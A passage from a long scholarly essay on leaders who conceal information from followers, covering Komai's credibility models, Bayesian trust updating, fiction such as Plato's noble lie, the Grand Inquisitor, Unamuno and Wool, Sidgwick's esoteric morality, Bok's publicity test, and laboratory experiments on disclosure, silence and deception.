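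A leader doesn't have to be selfless to be credible in these models. Komai defines a leader as credible if followers who see her endorsement want to take part, which they do as long as her incentives are not too far from theirs. In the example, she could receive a bonus of up to 10 and still have no reason to join in the bad state. Bolton and colleagues describe a related problem in which very high pay may lead employees to conclude that the chief executive works hard for the money and not because the project deserves it.

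In *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, Komai and Stegeman (2010) model a group whose performance depends mainly on whether its leader is credible. If she is, her followers neither shirk nor fail to coordinate. If she isn't, they ignore her, and the results are very inefficient. Credibility is more likely to fail in a large organisation.

A change to the example suggests one reason why size matters. In this version there is no bonus, the leader has 12 followers instead of four, and *b* is 1 in the bad state instead of 0. If everyone follows her into a bad project, she gets 12 for a cost of 10. She would therefore like them to join bad projects as well as the other two kinds, so it is no longer worthwhile for each of them to follow her every time. She isn't cheating them, since each would finish 2 ahead if all 13 joined. But each follower compares his own cost with his own *r*, whereas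 she also counts everyone she brings along.

Komai and Stegeman propose appointing several leaders, or one with a high cost of acting. According to an earlier dissertation, *An Economic Theory of Leadership* (2003), having several informed leaders dilutes the power of leadership, which can restore credibility but can't achieve the best possible result. In the group of 13, this might work by dividing the members into two sections, each of which sees only its own leader, so that neither leader has more than six followers. A leader who joined in the bad state would gain at most 6 from her section at a cost of 10, so she stays out. Her joining is therefore informative again, and her section follows her. The group gives up the small gain available in the bad state to secure the large gains in the other two states.

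Adding leaders wouldn't help if they all received the bonus of 15, since they would all join in every state. An inner circle whose members profit from the same secret is in this position, however large it is. One deputy without the bonus would help the followers more than five with it. The followers could also choose a leader who is too busy to join lightly. If joining reduced the biased leader's payoff by 20, she would lose 5 overall in the bad state and stay out, but she would still gain by leading the others into the middling project. For the same reason, the dissertation argues that groups should sometimes promote less cooperative people, meaning those who are lazy or busy rather than disagreeable.

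All these remedies assume that the followers know about the bonus. If they don't, they follow the leader into the bad project and lose 10 each, and their average falls to about 5.7, less than they would get with full information, whether or not she had a bonus. They could protect themselves when the state of the project was a shallow secret by discounting her example, but they have no reason to do so when the bonus is a deep secret.

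Komai suggests the Iraq war as a real example, in which the American public followed an unrepresentative leader into a project it would have avoided if fully informed. The suggestion comes in a footnote, without evidence about what voters knew or would have chosen.

### Trust after exposure

Komai restricts the model to groups that come together once, such as a task force. Members of a lasting group can learn about their leader from information revealed later, which gives a biased leader a reason for restraint. In an experiment reported in *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) found that leaders protected their credibility by passing up some chances to give profitable advice.

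Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much members should learn from discovering that their leader concealed something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that members think there is a 90 per cent chance that their leader is trustworthy. They believe a trustworthy leader would conceal a matter of this kind 20 per cent of the time, and an untrustworthy one 80 per cent of the time. Then they find out that she concealed it.

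The members start with odds of 9 to 1 that the leader is trustworthy. An untrustworthy leader is four times as likely to conceal information as a trustworthy one, so exposing one concealment divides the odds by four, to 2.25 to 1, and lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.69. A second exposure divides the odds by four again and lowers trust to 0.36.

If members know in advance that the rules require leaders to withhold certain matters, concealment is weaker evidence that a leader is untrustworthy. Suppose that under such rules trustworthy leaders withhold these matters 70 per cent of the time, while untrustworthy leaders still do so 80 per cent of the time. Members then learn little about a leader's trustworthiness from discovering that she withheld something.

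| What members learn | Trust without a rule | Trust with an announced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| She concealed one matter | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| She concealed a second | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| She disclosed the first matter instead | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The last row shows the rule's drawback. If everyone expects leaders to withhold information, members also learn less about a leader from her openness. A rule that made both good and bad leaders withhold every time would fully protect trust, but members could no longer tell the two apart by what a leader told them.

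A leader can't get the same protection by announcing a rule after the exposure, because members will judge her by what they expected when she made the choice. The second fall also depends on the two concealments being separate decisions. If the second exposure only adds detail to the first, dividing the odds by four again counts the same evidence twice.

Before any exposure, the formula can move trust in the wrong direction. Suppose that half of all concealments come to light, and that members can't distinguish a leader who conceals nothing from one who hasn't been caught. Hearing nothing then raises their trust from 0.90 to 0.93, even if the leader is concealing something. In this model, an undiscovered secret leaves trust slightly too high, and exposure corrects the error.

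### What the models leave out

Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, objected that Hermalin's model has no role for inspiration. The models have no role for resentment either. A follower who learns afterwards that a project was only middling has gained 9 and had already allowed for an even chance of that outcome, so the model predicts no complaint. A real follower might still object that the leader had counted on his ignorance. If people feel duped after discovering a deep secret, as Pozen expects, their trust would fall further than Bayes' rule justifies. They might also refuse to cooperate even when refusing leaves them worse off.

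Members in these models also make only one decision, about the leader's project. The crew of the polar station had others to make, such as how much water to use each day, and through ignorance they lost a share of the ration that they could never recover. In the worked example, if people who knew that the state was middling could turn to some other activity worth 12 to each of them, ignorance would leave each member 3 worse off instead of 9 better off. A calculation that counts only contributions to the leader's project will miss such losses.

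The leader in the example always reads the state correctly, but leaders can be wrong. Suppose she sometimes mistakes the bad state for the middling one. Followers who know how often this happens should still follow her if she does it no more than 30 per cent of the time, because the average *r* after she joins is then at least 10. If they think she never makes mistakes, they will follow her however often she does, and each lose 10 whenever she misreads the bad state. The model also omits the possibility that a follower would have noticed the error if she had shown him the figures. Bolton and colleagues recommend a leader who holds firmly to her course, because this helps everyone else to coordinate, but who does not ignore overwhelming evidence of disaster.

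Finally, the followers are free to refuse, which limits the damage a biased leader can do. Members of a closed group often don't have that freedom. If the leader with the bonus of 15 could order the four followers to join in the bad state, she would gain 5 and they would lose 40 between them. Her credibility wouldn't matter, because she wouldn't need them to believe her.

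## Fiction and thought experiments about justified concealment

Novelists and philosophers have written about three subjects that the formal models leave out: whether followers come to resent their leader, how she lives with what she knows, and whether she can be right to keep people ignorant for their own good.

Fiction can isolate one premise of an argument for concealment. A real director can only suspect that the truth would start a panic, but an author can stipulate that it would, and readers can then consider whether this justifies her silence. Their answers may reveal intuitions they didn't know they had, for instance that a sad liar seems more forgivable than a rich one. An author can also describe the private thoughts of someone who keeps a secret for decades, which no interviewer can observe. But a story can't show how often an outcome occurs, because the author chooses it. An author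 could just as easily have a polar crew thank the director at the end of the winter as imprison her. The same limit applies to scenarios written as forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, in which a company keeps its most capable AI systems to itself.

### Comforting beliefs

In Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates designs an ideal city and proposes to unite it with a "noble lie". Citizens would be told that their upbringing was a dream and that they had really grown beneath the earth, with their weapons, until the earth gave birth to them. They must therefore defend the land as their mother and treat one another as brothers. They would also be told that the god mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children mostly take after their parents, but a ruler must send a son with brass in him to the workshops,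 and a farmer's child with gold joins the rulers.

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates hopes to persuade even the rulers to believe the noble lie. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would ever believe it, but thinks their descendants might. If he is right, once the founders die, nobody will know the tale is false, so nobody will be able to leak the secret or withdraw the tale if the city stops needing it.

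Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Grand Inquisitor*, a chapter of *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), depicts leaders who knowingly hide a secret from the people they rule. Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha a story in which Christ returns to Spain during the Inquisition. The old cardinal who serves as Grand Inquisitor arrests him and explains why he must burn. The Inquisitor says that a hundred thousand rulers carry a secret that makes them miserable so that thousands of millions of other people can be happy. The rulers promise these people heaven but expect them to find only death beyond the grave. Alyosha guesses that the Inquisitor doesn't believe in God, and Ivan agrees that this is the whole secret. Christ answers the Inquisitor with a kiss. The Inquisitor releases him and tells him never to return, but keeps to his idea, and nothing changes for everyone else in the city.

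Don Manuel, the village priest in the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno's *San Manuel Bueno, mártir* (1931), has a similar secret. He cannot believe in life after death, but his parishioners adore him and suspect nothing. When about a thousand of them recite the creed together, he falls silent before the words about resurrection and everlasting life, and their voices hide his silence. He goes beyond withholding his disbelief, since he also preaches about the next world.

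Two people learn the truth while Don Manuel is alive. Lázaro, an unbeliever back from America, asks the priest whether saying mass has made him believe, and Don Manuel's eyes fill with tears. He asks Lázaro to pretend to believe for the village's sake, rather than trying to convert him, and Lázaro takes communion in front of neighbours who rejoice at having won him back. Lázaro then tells his sister Ángela, the narrator, because he expects her to guess half the truth anyway and thinks that would be worse. As Simmel would have expected, the secret ties the two men together. Don Manuel admits that he told Lázaro because he would otherwise have ended up shouting it in the square.

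Don Manuel hides his unbelief because he thinks simple people could not live with the truth. After his death, the bishop gathers material for his beatification and questions Ángela, who tells him everything except the most important fact, that the priest did not believe. She is sure the villagers would not have understood a confession. Unamuno adds in an epilogue that they would not have believed one either, because they judged the priest by his actions rather than his words. Unamuno did not always share the priest's views. *"San Manuel Bueno, mártir", novela*, a study of the book, quotes Unamuno declaring in 1911 that his motto was truth before peace.

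### Dangerous knowledge

Don Manuel feared that the truth would make people despair. In other stories the leaders fear what people might do with it.

In Hugh Howey's *Wool* (2012), thousands of people live in an underground silo and believe they are the last humans. The air outside is deadly. Anyone who asks to leave must go, in a protective suit that soon fails, and is expected to clean the camera lenses that show everyone else the dead landscape. The head of the silo's IT department knows that other silos exist. He also knows that the people sent out always clean the lenses because their visors show them green hills and a blue sky, which they want those inside to see too. Allison, the sheriff's wife, recovers some deleted files and works out that somebody can fake such pictures. She concludes that the grey view indoors is fake, asks to go out, and dies because that view was real. Learning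 only part of what is being concealed can be more dangerous than learning none of it. When workers on the lowest floors later learn that the department makes the suits to fail, they revolt, and many people die.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, invented dath ilan, a fictional world much like Earth whose people are far better at cooperating. Its Keepers look after ideas that are dangerous to know. Some generations ago, the highest Keeper told a closed assembly of 324 elected representatives that the universe had proved harsher than anyone had hoped. She wanted limits on several technologies and much more surveillance. She also wanted about a fifth of the world's cleverest people to pretend to retire and then work on a secret project. She could have explained her reasons to the 324, but there were no precautions against leaks yet, and doing so would have added to the risk.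 Yudkowsky has said he assumes the danger was artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason about anything a person can.

Ordinary people in dath ilan know that the Keepers have secrets, and they see some of the effects. The Keepers can bet in prediction markets, where the odds on future events help settle policy. One character recalls them betting against more computer science in schools, with no explanation except that people would later vote it a bad idea. He finds this credible, but he also notices that corrupt Keepers could steer the world in the same way.

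Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, a comic story set in the same world, takes up that worry. Vellam, a cheese inspector of average intelligence, has worked out that the Keepers are hiding artificial general intelligence. He now lives in their secret laboratory, where one resident in ten came after working out the secret. The explanation bothers him because the Keepers have erased far more of the world's history than hiding the pace of computer progress would require. He raises this with a Keeper, who has sworn never to lie but may mislead people with true statements. She questions his evidence and assumptions, and he notices that she never tells him he is wrong.

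He has found a weakness in an oath like hers. If a leader denies false suspicions but is vague about true ones, her vagueness reveals the secret. To avoid this, she has to refuse to comment on false suspicions too, from the beginning.

The laboratory turns out to be a cover. The universe is full of superintelligent beings indifferent to human welfare, historical records described the bargains people had struck with them, and the Keepers use the AI secret to test the character of anyone who discovers it. Vellam passes the test and becomes a Keeper. Unlike the junior members of the Illuminati, he kept looking for another conspiracy after uncovering the first. Exposure still does the Keepers no harm, because they recruit the person who found them out.

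### Testing the argument for concealment

Most of these leaders rely on some version of one argument, which has four premises:

1. The truth would do grave harm if people knew it.
2. The leaders judge this correctly.
3. They will not exploit the position that secrecy gives them.
4. No milder course would prevent the harm.

Grave harm can come from one person misusing information or from many people despairing at it, and the two risks call for different amounts of secrecy. Suppose that each person who learns how to build a dangerous machine has a one-in-a-million chance of trying. Telling a thousand people then carries a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody tries, while telling ten million makes it almost certain, even if nearly all of them are sensible. Despair is different because telling one more villager that the priest has lost his faith mainly endangers that villager. A leader who fears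 despair can therefore tell a few people and see how they react. The priest, Don Manuel, did this unintentionally. Ángela wept all night after learning the truth but went on believing, though by her fifties she is no longer sure. One case proves little, but this is the only test of his theory that the truth would bring despair, and the result doesn't support it.

The harm done by a hidden truth is easy to confuse with the harm done by learning that leaders hid it. The rebels in *Wool* are reacting to the poisoned air and the existence of other silos, but they are also angry that their leaders deceived them and sent people out to die. A leader who points to the uproar that exposure would cause may be treating an effect of her own concealment as a reason to continue it, and this reason grows stronger every year.

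Authors usually assume that the leaders judge the harm correctly, since they can simply write the story that way. Unamuno gives readers a reason to doubt it. If the villagers would not have believed a confession, as his epilogue claims, then a confession could not have destroyed their faith, and the priest's lifelong silence would have protected them from very little, however much he suffered for it. Neither he nor Lázaro considers this. They discuss the secret only with each other and Ángela, and all three want to spare the village.

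Plato saw the danger that leaders would exploit secrecy. In Book II of *The Republic*, Glaucon tells of a man with a ring that makes him invisible. The man seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne, and Glaucon claims that nobody, however just, would resist such a ring. Socrates' guardians have power over citizens brought up on a myth, so he wants to test the guardians from childhood with fears and pleasures. He also forbids them to own land, gold or any house or storeroom that others cannot enter, and has them eat together on a fixed allowance. In the terms of the formal models, these rules remove the leader's private bonus. If the guardians ever acquire property, he warns, they will turn from helpers into masters and fear their own townsmen more than any foreign enemy. The head of IT in *Wool* faces no such limits, and he condemns a new sheriff to go outside when her inquiries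 come too close to what he is hiding.

Alyosha thinks the Inquisitor's noble sorrow is a fantasy, and that such men want only power and "filthy earthly gain". Ivan replies that one sincere sufferer among them would be enough for a tragedy. Both could be right, but the people under an Inquisitor couldn't tell whether he was sincere or greedy, because he would promise heaven and burn heretics in either case. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee restraint. When Lázaro suggests founding a farm workers' union, Don Manuel refuses to take part. He says that religion isn't there to settle economic conflicts and that the people should have their opium. He takes nothing for himself, but his secret has left him with a low opinion of what his villagers can make use of.

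The stories contain many milder options, including some that their characters ignore. Before telling Vellam anything, the Keeper warns him that 84 per cent of people regret learning a dangerous secret if their only reason was that they couldn't stand not knowing, and then she lets him choose. Don Manuel could have made way for a priest who believed, and the village carries on when a successor arrives after his death. In real disputes, the premise that no milder option exists is often the weakest, because the leader usually compares silence only with telling everybody everything at once. The director of the polar station also has milder options, such as rationing the water without giving a reason.

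### Sidgwick's secret morality

Someone could accept all four premises and still object that the leaders have no right to decide this for others. Philosophers have debated the question mainly in connection with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), considered whether utilitarians should allow exceptions to generally useful rules, such as telling the truth. He concluded that an act may be right if it stays secret and wrong if it becomes known, and that it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He also saw that this conclusion could do harm in the wrong hands, and wrote that it "should itself be kept esoteric", or reserved for a few. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi, 2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if, supposing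 it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defended Sidgwick, and supplied a case for each of his claims. A Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), gives them as follows:

- Morality may require comfortable people to give away everything they can spare. If saying so would only make the public cynical, it is better to call for 10 per cent in public and tell the rare person who could do more, in private, to do so.
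- An officer teaches a small, carefully chosen group to break terrorists under interrogation, and teaches everybody else to treat prisoners humanely.
- A general quietly spares a deserter who has two small children, then destroys the records so that no other father feels free to run.
- A surgeon could let one patient die on the operating table and save four others with the organs, and nobody would ever suspect.

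They accept that the surgeon would be right to kill the patient if secrecy were perfect. But they say that real surgeons can never be certain of secrecy, so the best advice, even in private, is probably never to consider killing a patient. They explain that if patients knew doctors might kill them for their organs, they would be afraid to go to hospital, and their health would suffer. Patients' trust depends on what they believe the rule to be, so learning of a secret exception could drive them away even if no surgeon had ever used it.

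The surgeon's case offers limited support for concealment by a leader because its justification depends on perfect secrecy, which an organisation can hardly ever expect. The surgeon acts once and alone, whereas a director who conceals a failing well needs four deputies to stay silent for weeks.

Other philosophers reject secret moralities on principle. John Rawls held that moral principles must be ones that everybody could know and accept. In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Hooker (2010) explains that this requires moral rules to be fit to teach, to guide behaviour and to justify that behaviour to others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that nobody should settle by definition what a person ought to do. It remains a real question whether the general should spare the deserter, even if he could never defend the decision publicly.

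Bernard Williams had a more political objection. He called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a British colonial governor, because it lets an elite rule people by a theory it keeps from them. The objection applies even to a wise and honest governor, since the people he governs still can't examine his reasons or reject them. It also casts doubt on the premise that leaders judge correctly, because a governor who hides the truth from subjects he is sure can't handle it gives them no chance to prove him wrong.

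The doctrine also damages the credibility of anyone known to hold it. Singer once argued that people should give away all their surplus wealth, but in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan he asked for roughly 10 per cent of income. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan concluded that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. A reader objected that Singer might only have changed his emphasis. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because Singer would say the same thing in either case, and 10 per cent is also the figure in the paper's own example. Similarly, if a director tells her crew that she would lie to them for their own good, they will have trouble knowing whether to believe her reassuring bulletins.

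### Secrecy under a public rule

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed judging a deceptive practice by whether the people who want to deceive could defend it to reasonable members of the public, including those they mean to deceive. She extended this approach to secrecy in *Secrets* (1982). She did not think a leader could settle the matter alone or by asking her deputies, because would-be liars overrate their reasons and their friends tend to agree with them.

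This still allows some secrecy. Nobody can defend a secret in public without revealing it, but people can debate a practice without knowing the particular facts it will conceal. Bok gives the example of unmarked police cars. Voters can permit or forbid them, and drivers know that the police use them but not which cars they are.

The polar station could have a rule of this kind. The director reads it out before the last aircraft of the autumn leaves, so anyone who objects can still leave. She may conceal a fault in the water, food or heating for up to seven days while the engineers try to repair it, but she must tell the doctor at once, and the crew will see the full log in spring. Under this rule, the crew hears about the failing well on day 7, when 318,000 litres remain for 113 days. That leaves each person about 28 litres a day, compared with 30 if she had spoken immediately. The crew can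 estimate this loss in advance, because they normally use 42,000 litres a week, and weigh it against being spared alarm over every fault that the engineers fix within the seven days.

Some kinds of concealment would fail if leaders announced them in advance. Adults who had just voted to adopt the noble lie about their origins would not believe it, although their children might. The Inquisitor could hardly ask people to approve a policy of promising them a heaven that doesn't exist. A lie usually stops working once people know of the plan to tell it, but a rule that permits silence about certain matters for a certain time still works after everybody has heard it. This gives leaders a practical reason to prefer withholding to lying, apart from any moral difference.

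A public rule is hardest to write when naming the subject would reveal the secret. The Keepers can't announce that they are hiding artificial general intelligence. A rule that they will hide whatever they consider too dangerous would fail Pozen's test of meaningful notice, because nobody who agreed to it would guess that the world's history would disappear. They could leave the subject vague but specify everything else, such as who decides, who outside the inner circle hears the reasons, and when the secret expires. The 324 representatives might have insisted that ten of them, drawn by lot, hear the highest Keeper's reasons every year and vote on whether to continue. This would add some risk of a leak, but the Keepers would no longer be the only people judging whether the secret was still worth keeping.

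## Laboratory experiments on leaders who know more than their followers

In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe how followers respond to a better-informed leader, rather than assume it as economists do. The researchers pay volunteers to play a simple game and randomly assign who knows what.

### Projects that only the leader can judge

In *Leadership and information in a single‐shot collective action game*, Komai, Grossman and Deters (2011) compared projects whose return everyone knew with projects whose return only the leader knew. Leaders could commit to a project at some cost, and the others could then follow. When an informed member would do best by free riding, groups cooperated more if only the leader knew the return. When the problem was coordination, with people glad to join if they expected others to, sharing the information may have worked better.

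Komai and Grossman (2008), in *Leadership and Gender*, used a game in which each member of a three-person group has $10 and either keeps it or invests it in a project that is equally likely to be good, middling or bad. The table shows the final payoff in dollars for each person who invests and each person who doesn't.

| Number investing | Good project: investor / non-investor | Middling project: investor / non-investor | Bad project: investor / non-investor |
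|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 / – | 13 / – | 0 / – |
| Two | 13 / 17 | 9 / 15 | 0 / 8 |
| One | 7 / 14 | 5 / 12 | 0 / 9 |
| None | – / 10 | – / 10 | – / 10 |

As in the formal model behind the game, ignorance makes a follower willing to join a middling project, though here only by a small margin. If the other two invest, a follower who knows the project is middling gets 13 by joining and 15 by staying out, while one who knows only that it isn't bad can expect 16.50 by joining and 16 by staying out. The leader gains nothing by keeping him ignorant of a good project, since the payoff of 20 is the best reason to join.

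Komai and Grossman ran this game with 120 people for ten rounds, reshuffling groups and leaders each time. Leaders invested in 119 of the 127 good projects and only one of the 133 bad ones, so their choices were informative, and followers were roughly 70 percentage points more likely to invest if the leader had. This willingness to follow did not decline significantly over the ten rounds, even though people learned their earnings after each one and could often work out that the project had been only middling. Followers don't seem to have resented being led into such projects, but the rules stated that only the leader would see the return, and followers were unlikely to be angry with a leader for following the rules.

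The experiment was mainly about gender. Female leaders invested less often in middling projects when followers knew their gender, although followers treated male and female leaders alike. An informed leader can therefore fail to help the group because she expects nobody to follow her.

Potters and colleagues found a similar result with pairs instead of groups of three. Weber describes it using his weekend example. Workers who didn't know the value of the work followed a working boss 81 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for those who did. When the value was moderate, uninformed workers came in 64 per cent of the time and informed workers very rarely did. Both people gained when the worker joined the boss, since each got 150 if both worked and 100 if neither did.

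### Leaders who decide what to reveal

In those experiments, the researchers decided what followers could know. According to *Leadership and the effective choice of information regime* (2017), leaders often make this decision themselves. The paper examines whether they will withhold information when doing so would help the group. An earlier conference paper by Grossman, Komai and Benie, *Are Claims Of Transparency All They Are Cracked Up To Be?*, gives detailed results on the same question. Its experiment used the payoffs in the table, but each group played only once. Of the 222 participants, 74 were leaders. Each leader decided whether to invest, and then whether to tell the two followers what kind of project it was. A leader who told them had to tell the truth.

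All 20 leaders with a good project revealed it, as did 12 of the 13 with a bad one. Of the 41 with a middling project, for whom silence is the best choice in theory, 24 withheld the information. However, silence only helps if the leader also invests, and only four of the 24 did. The other 20 gave their followers no reason to join.

Leaders who invested and stayed silent attracted more support. Six of their eight followers joined, compared with six of the 18 whose leader invested and told them that the project was middling. If followers decided independently at those rates, a leader could expect a payoff of about 11 for investing silently, 7.7 for investing openly and between 10.5 and 10.8 for not investing. The gain from investing silently rather than not investing was small, so a cautious leader might well have avoided the risk. Eight followers are also too few to show much about how often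 people will follow. The one leader who withheld the truth about a bad project also invested in it, and one of the two followers joined. The leader and that follower lost everything they had put in, so the leader's choice was more likely a mistake than an attempt to exploit anyone.

The followers knew they might not learn what kind of project they had, but they didn't know that this was up to the leader. They therefore couldn't blame the leader for keeping it from them, so the experiment can't show whether they would have minded. Grossman and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Norman, Avolio and Luthans in which people could judge a leader's openness. The researchers asked 304 working adults to read one of four accounts of a leader in a fictitious company that was about to cut jobs. Readers rated the leader as more trustworthy and effective when the leader was both transparent and psychologically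 positive. But they learned how open the leader was from the account they read, and as Grossman and colleagues point out, real followers can't check this until after they have acted.

### What silence gives away

Followers who know that a leader could have spoken can draw conclusions from her silence. Economists argue that under some conditions these conclusions make it impossible to hide anything, an argument known as unravelling.

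Suppose the director of a polar station has a gauge reading from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), each equally likely. She can show it to the crew or say nothing, but she can't falsify it, and she wants them to think it is high. If directors never showed their readings, the crew would assume the average, which is 3. A director with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show hers. Once the crew expects this, silence means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a director with a 3 will show hers too. Silence now means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a director with a 2 also shows hers. Only a director with a 1 stays silent, and the crew can therefore infer her reading.

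Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this prediction in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a two-person game of this kind. Senders disclosed favourable information but often withheld less favourable information, and they benefited because receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The players also stated their beliefs. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be too trusting, and on average their expectations were accurate. Receivers remained too trusting unless they got repeated feedback on what senders had withheld.

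Members of a closed group rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn what a leader withheld on any given occasion. Unravelling also can't begin if the secret is deep. The crew can interpret the director's silence about the gauge only if they know that the gauge exists and that she has read it.

The unravelling argument also applies to the leaders' behaviour in the experiment by Grossman and colleagues. They revealed every good project and nearly every bad one, so 24 of the 25 silences concerned a middling project. A follower who knew that leaders were choosing what to reveal, and had seen a few rounds, could have worked out that silence meant a middling project and stayed out. The benefit that the theory predicts would then have disappeared. To preserve it, leaders would have had to keep quiet about good projects as well, even though telling everyone would have helped, so that silence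 did not identify a middling project.

### Advice that may mislead

The leaders in these games had little reason to mislead anyone. Cooper and colleagues gave leaders such a reason, and found that they gave up some profitable chances to protect their credibility. The 690 participants played in groups of five investors and an adviser, who acted as the leader. Each investor could keep 7 units of money or invest them. Investing paid one unit for each person who invested, plus the quality of the project, which ranged from 0 to 5. The adviser saw an estimate of the quality, which was right 80 per cent of the time in most versions of the game, and recommended whether to invest. Unless the quality was 0, she received 10 if everyone invested and 2 if anyone didn't. When the quality was 1, for example, full investment left each investor with 6 instead of 7 but raised the adviser's payoff from 2 to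 10.

The investors first played ten rounds without advice, and most stopped investing. The adviser then advised the group for 20 rounds and then another group for 20 more. In the four main versions of the experiment, 12 of the 84 advisers recommended investing whenever they themselves stood to gain. Another 24 held back when their estimate showed that investors couldn't profit, and 20 were more cautious still. The remaining 28 followed no clear rule.

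After an adviser gave bad advice by recommending a project of quality 0 or 1, fewer investors followed her next two recommendations to invest. By the third, the estimated effect had almost halved and was no longer statistically significant. But when she moved to a new group, its five investors saw a table of her earlier advice and its results. When she recommended investing, an average of 4.08 of them did so if she had given her first group no bad advice, 3.83 if she had given it once, and 2.92 if twice or more.

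To check that the advisers' past records caused this loss of influence, Cooper and colleagues used the false estimates that advisers had received by chance. Advisers who had given bad advice because of these estimates also lost followers in their new groups, so the loss was not purely a punishment for dishonesty. Weber describes another experiment in which people blamed leaders for bad luck. The experiment randomly assigned leaders to small groups, which find it easy to coordinate, or to large ones, which don't. Participants rated both sets of leaders equally straight after their speeches. By the end, leaders of the large, failing groups were rated almost 1.5 points lower on a nine-point scale, and members of those groups were more willing to pay to replace their leaders.

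Proof of honesty may have little value if followers judge leaders by results. In one version of the game, investors could see the adviser's estimate after each round and so check whether she had misled them, but this did not significantly raise anyone's earnings. Earnings did rise significantly when the estimates were right 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, even after allowing for the mistakes that the better estimates directly prevented.

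In another version, investors saw the estimate before deciding, so the adviser had no private information. When she recommended investing, an average of 4.00 of the five investors did so, compared with 4.01 in the basic version. After the analysis adjusted for chance, the investors earned more than in the basic version and the adviser earned no less. This fits the finding of Komai and colleagues on coordination. Investors mainly needed to know whether the others would invest, and the adviser could help with that without private information.

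Cooper and colleagues inferred the advisers' credibility from what the investors did. An investor who ignored a recommendation may have thought the adviser was lying or mistaken, or may have believed her but expected the others not to invest. In the last case, the adviser lacks what the researchers call social credibility. A leader can therefore lose her following even if every member privately trusts her.

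### Recovery after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the damage done by deception from that done by bad treatment. A participant started each round with $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. In fact, the researchers had scripted the partner's choices, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half the participants received a message falsely saying that the partner would return a substantial amount, so the two groups received the same bad treatment but differed in whether they had been lied to.

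People who had been treated badly but not deceived came to trust the partner again after a consistent run of fair behaviour. People who had been deceived never fully regained their trust, even after a promise, an apology and a run of fair rounds. A promise to change, sent just before the third round, sped up recovery, but it worked less well on people who had already received false messages. Anyone who took the $6 out of caution in a later round gave up the $9 that the partner would have returned.

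Schweitzer and colleagues expected this result because a lie makes the partner's motive clearer. A partner who returns nothing may be careless or confused, but one who first promises to return money and then keeps it all probably planned to do so. The lie also makes his next promise less believable, so he loses an easy way to repair trust.

The experiment made trust easier to recover in one respect than it often is in life. Participants who kept their money still saw what the partner would have returned, which gave them evidence that the partner had reformed. A member who no longer believes the director's bulletins and cannot check them may never find out that they have become accurate.

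A leader's response after exposure can also affect trust. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology earned more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial earned more when the accusation was dishonesty. A leader accused of concealment therefore has a reason to deny it, or to say that she forgot.

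Some lies can increase trust. *Prosocial Lies* (2014) cites a good deal of earlier research that found deception especially harmful to trust, but reports four studies that found an exception. In the trust game, people passed more money to someone who had told a lie meant to help another person, whether they had been lied to themselves or had only observed the lie. The paper treats passing money as a measure of trust in a person's benevolence, which is different from believing what that person says. For example, if a director lied to avoid frightening a crew, the crew might trust the director to share the last of the water fairly but still want someone else to check how much was left.

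### Secrecy that helps and deception that harms

Withholding information raised cooperation and deception reduced trust, but these results come from different situations. In the games where followers cooperated more when they knew less, the leader put her own money into the project and said nothing false, and followers usually met her only once. In the games where trust fell, people received a false promise or a bad recommendation, learned that it was false or bad, and then decided whether to rely on the same person again or on someone whose record they had seen.

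These experiments did not test how followers react when they discover that a leader has withheld information. The polar crew would be in this position if the director had merely left the well out of her bulletins and the mechanic then read out the well log. An experiment could keep groups together for 20 rounds and randomly assign leaders to withhold a piece of bad news, lie about it or disclose it. After the tenth round, half of the groups whose leaders had withheld the news or lied would learn what their leader had done. Comparing them with the other half would show the effect of exposure, and comparing exposed silence with exposed lies would show how much more, if at all, lying damages trust. Without such evidence, the claim that members forgive silence more readily than lies remains a reasonable guess.

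### An hour among strangers

Even that experiment would last about an hour and a half. Cooper and colleagues' sessions took about 90 minutes, and Komai and Grossman's took about 70. An investor who followed bad advice into a project of quality 1 lost 4 cents if the other four players also invested.

The leaders in these experiments also had a very limited role. In *Effective leadership across economic contexts*, Cooper, d'Adda and Weber (2024) let a randomly chosen person send messages to three workers, a definition of leadership they expect many scholars in the field to find narrow. The workers always did the same task, but the experimenters varied how they were paid. Having an active leader raised output substantially only when pay depended on the group's lowest producer. Since a change in the pay scheme can nearly remove a leader's influence, it would be rash to apply percentages from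 any of these games to a monastery or a weapons laboratory.

A participant could always refuse to join by keeping the money. This makes trust easy to measure, because people who don't trust the leader don't invest. Members of a closed group may have to go along with a leader they no longer believe, so the same measure would count their obedience as trust. Participants in Komai and Grossman's game also knew one another only by five-digit numbers and had no shared identity or career to protect.

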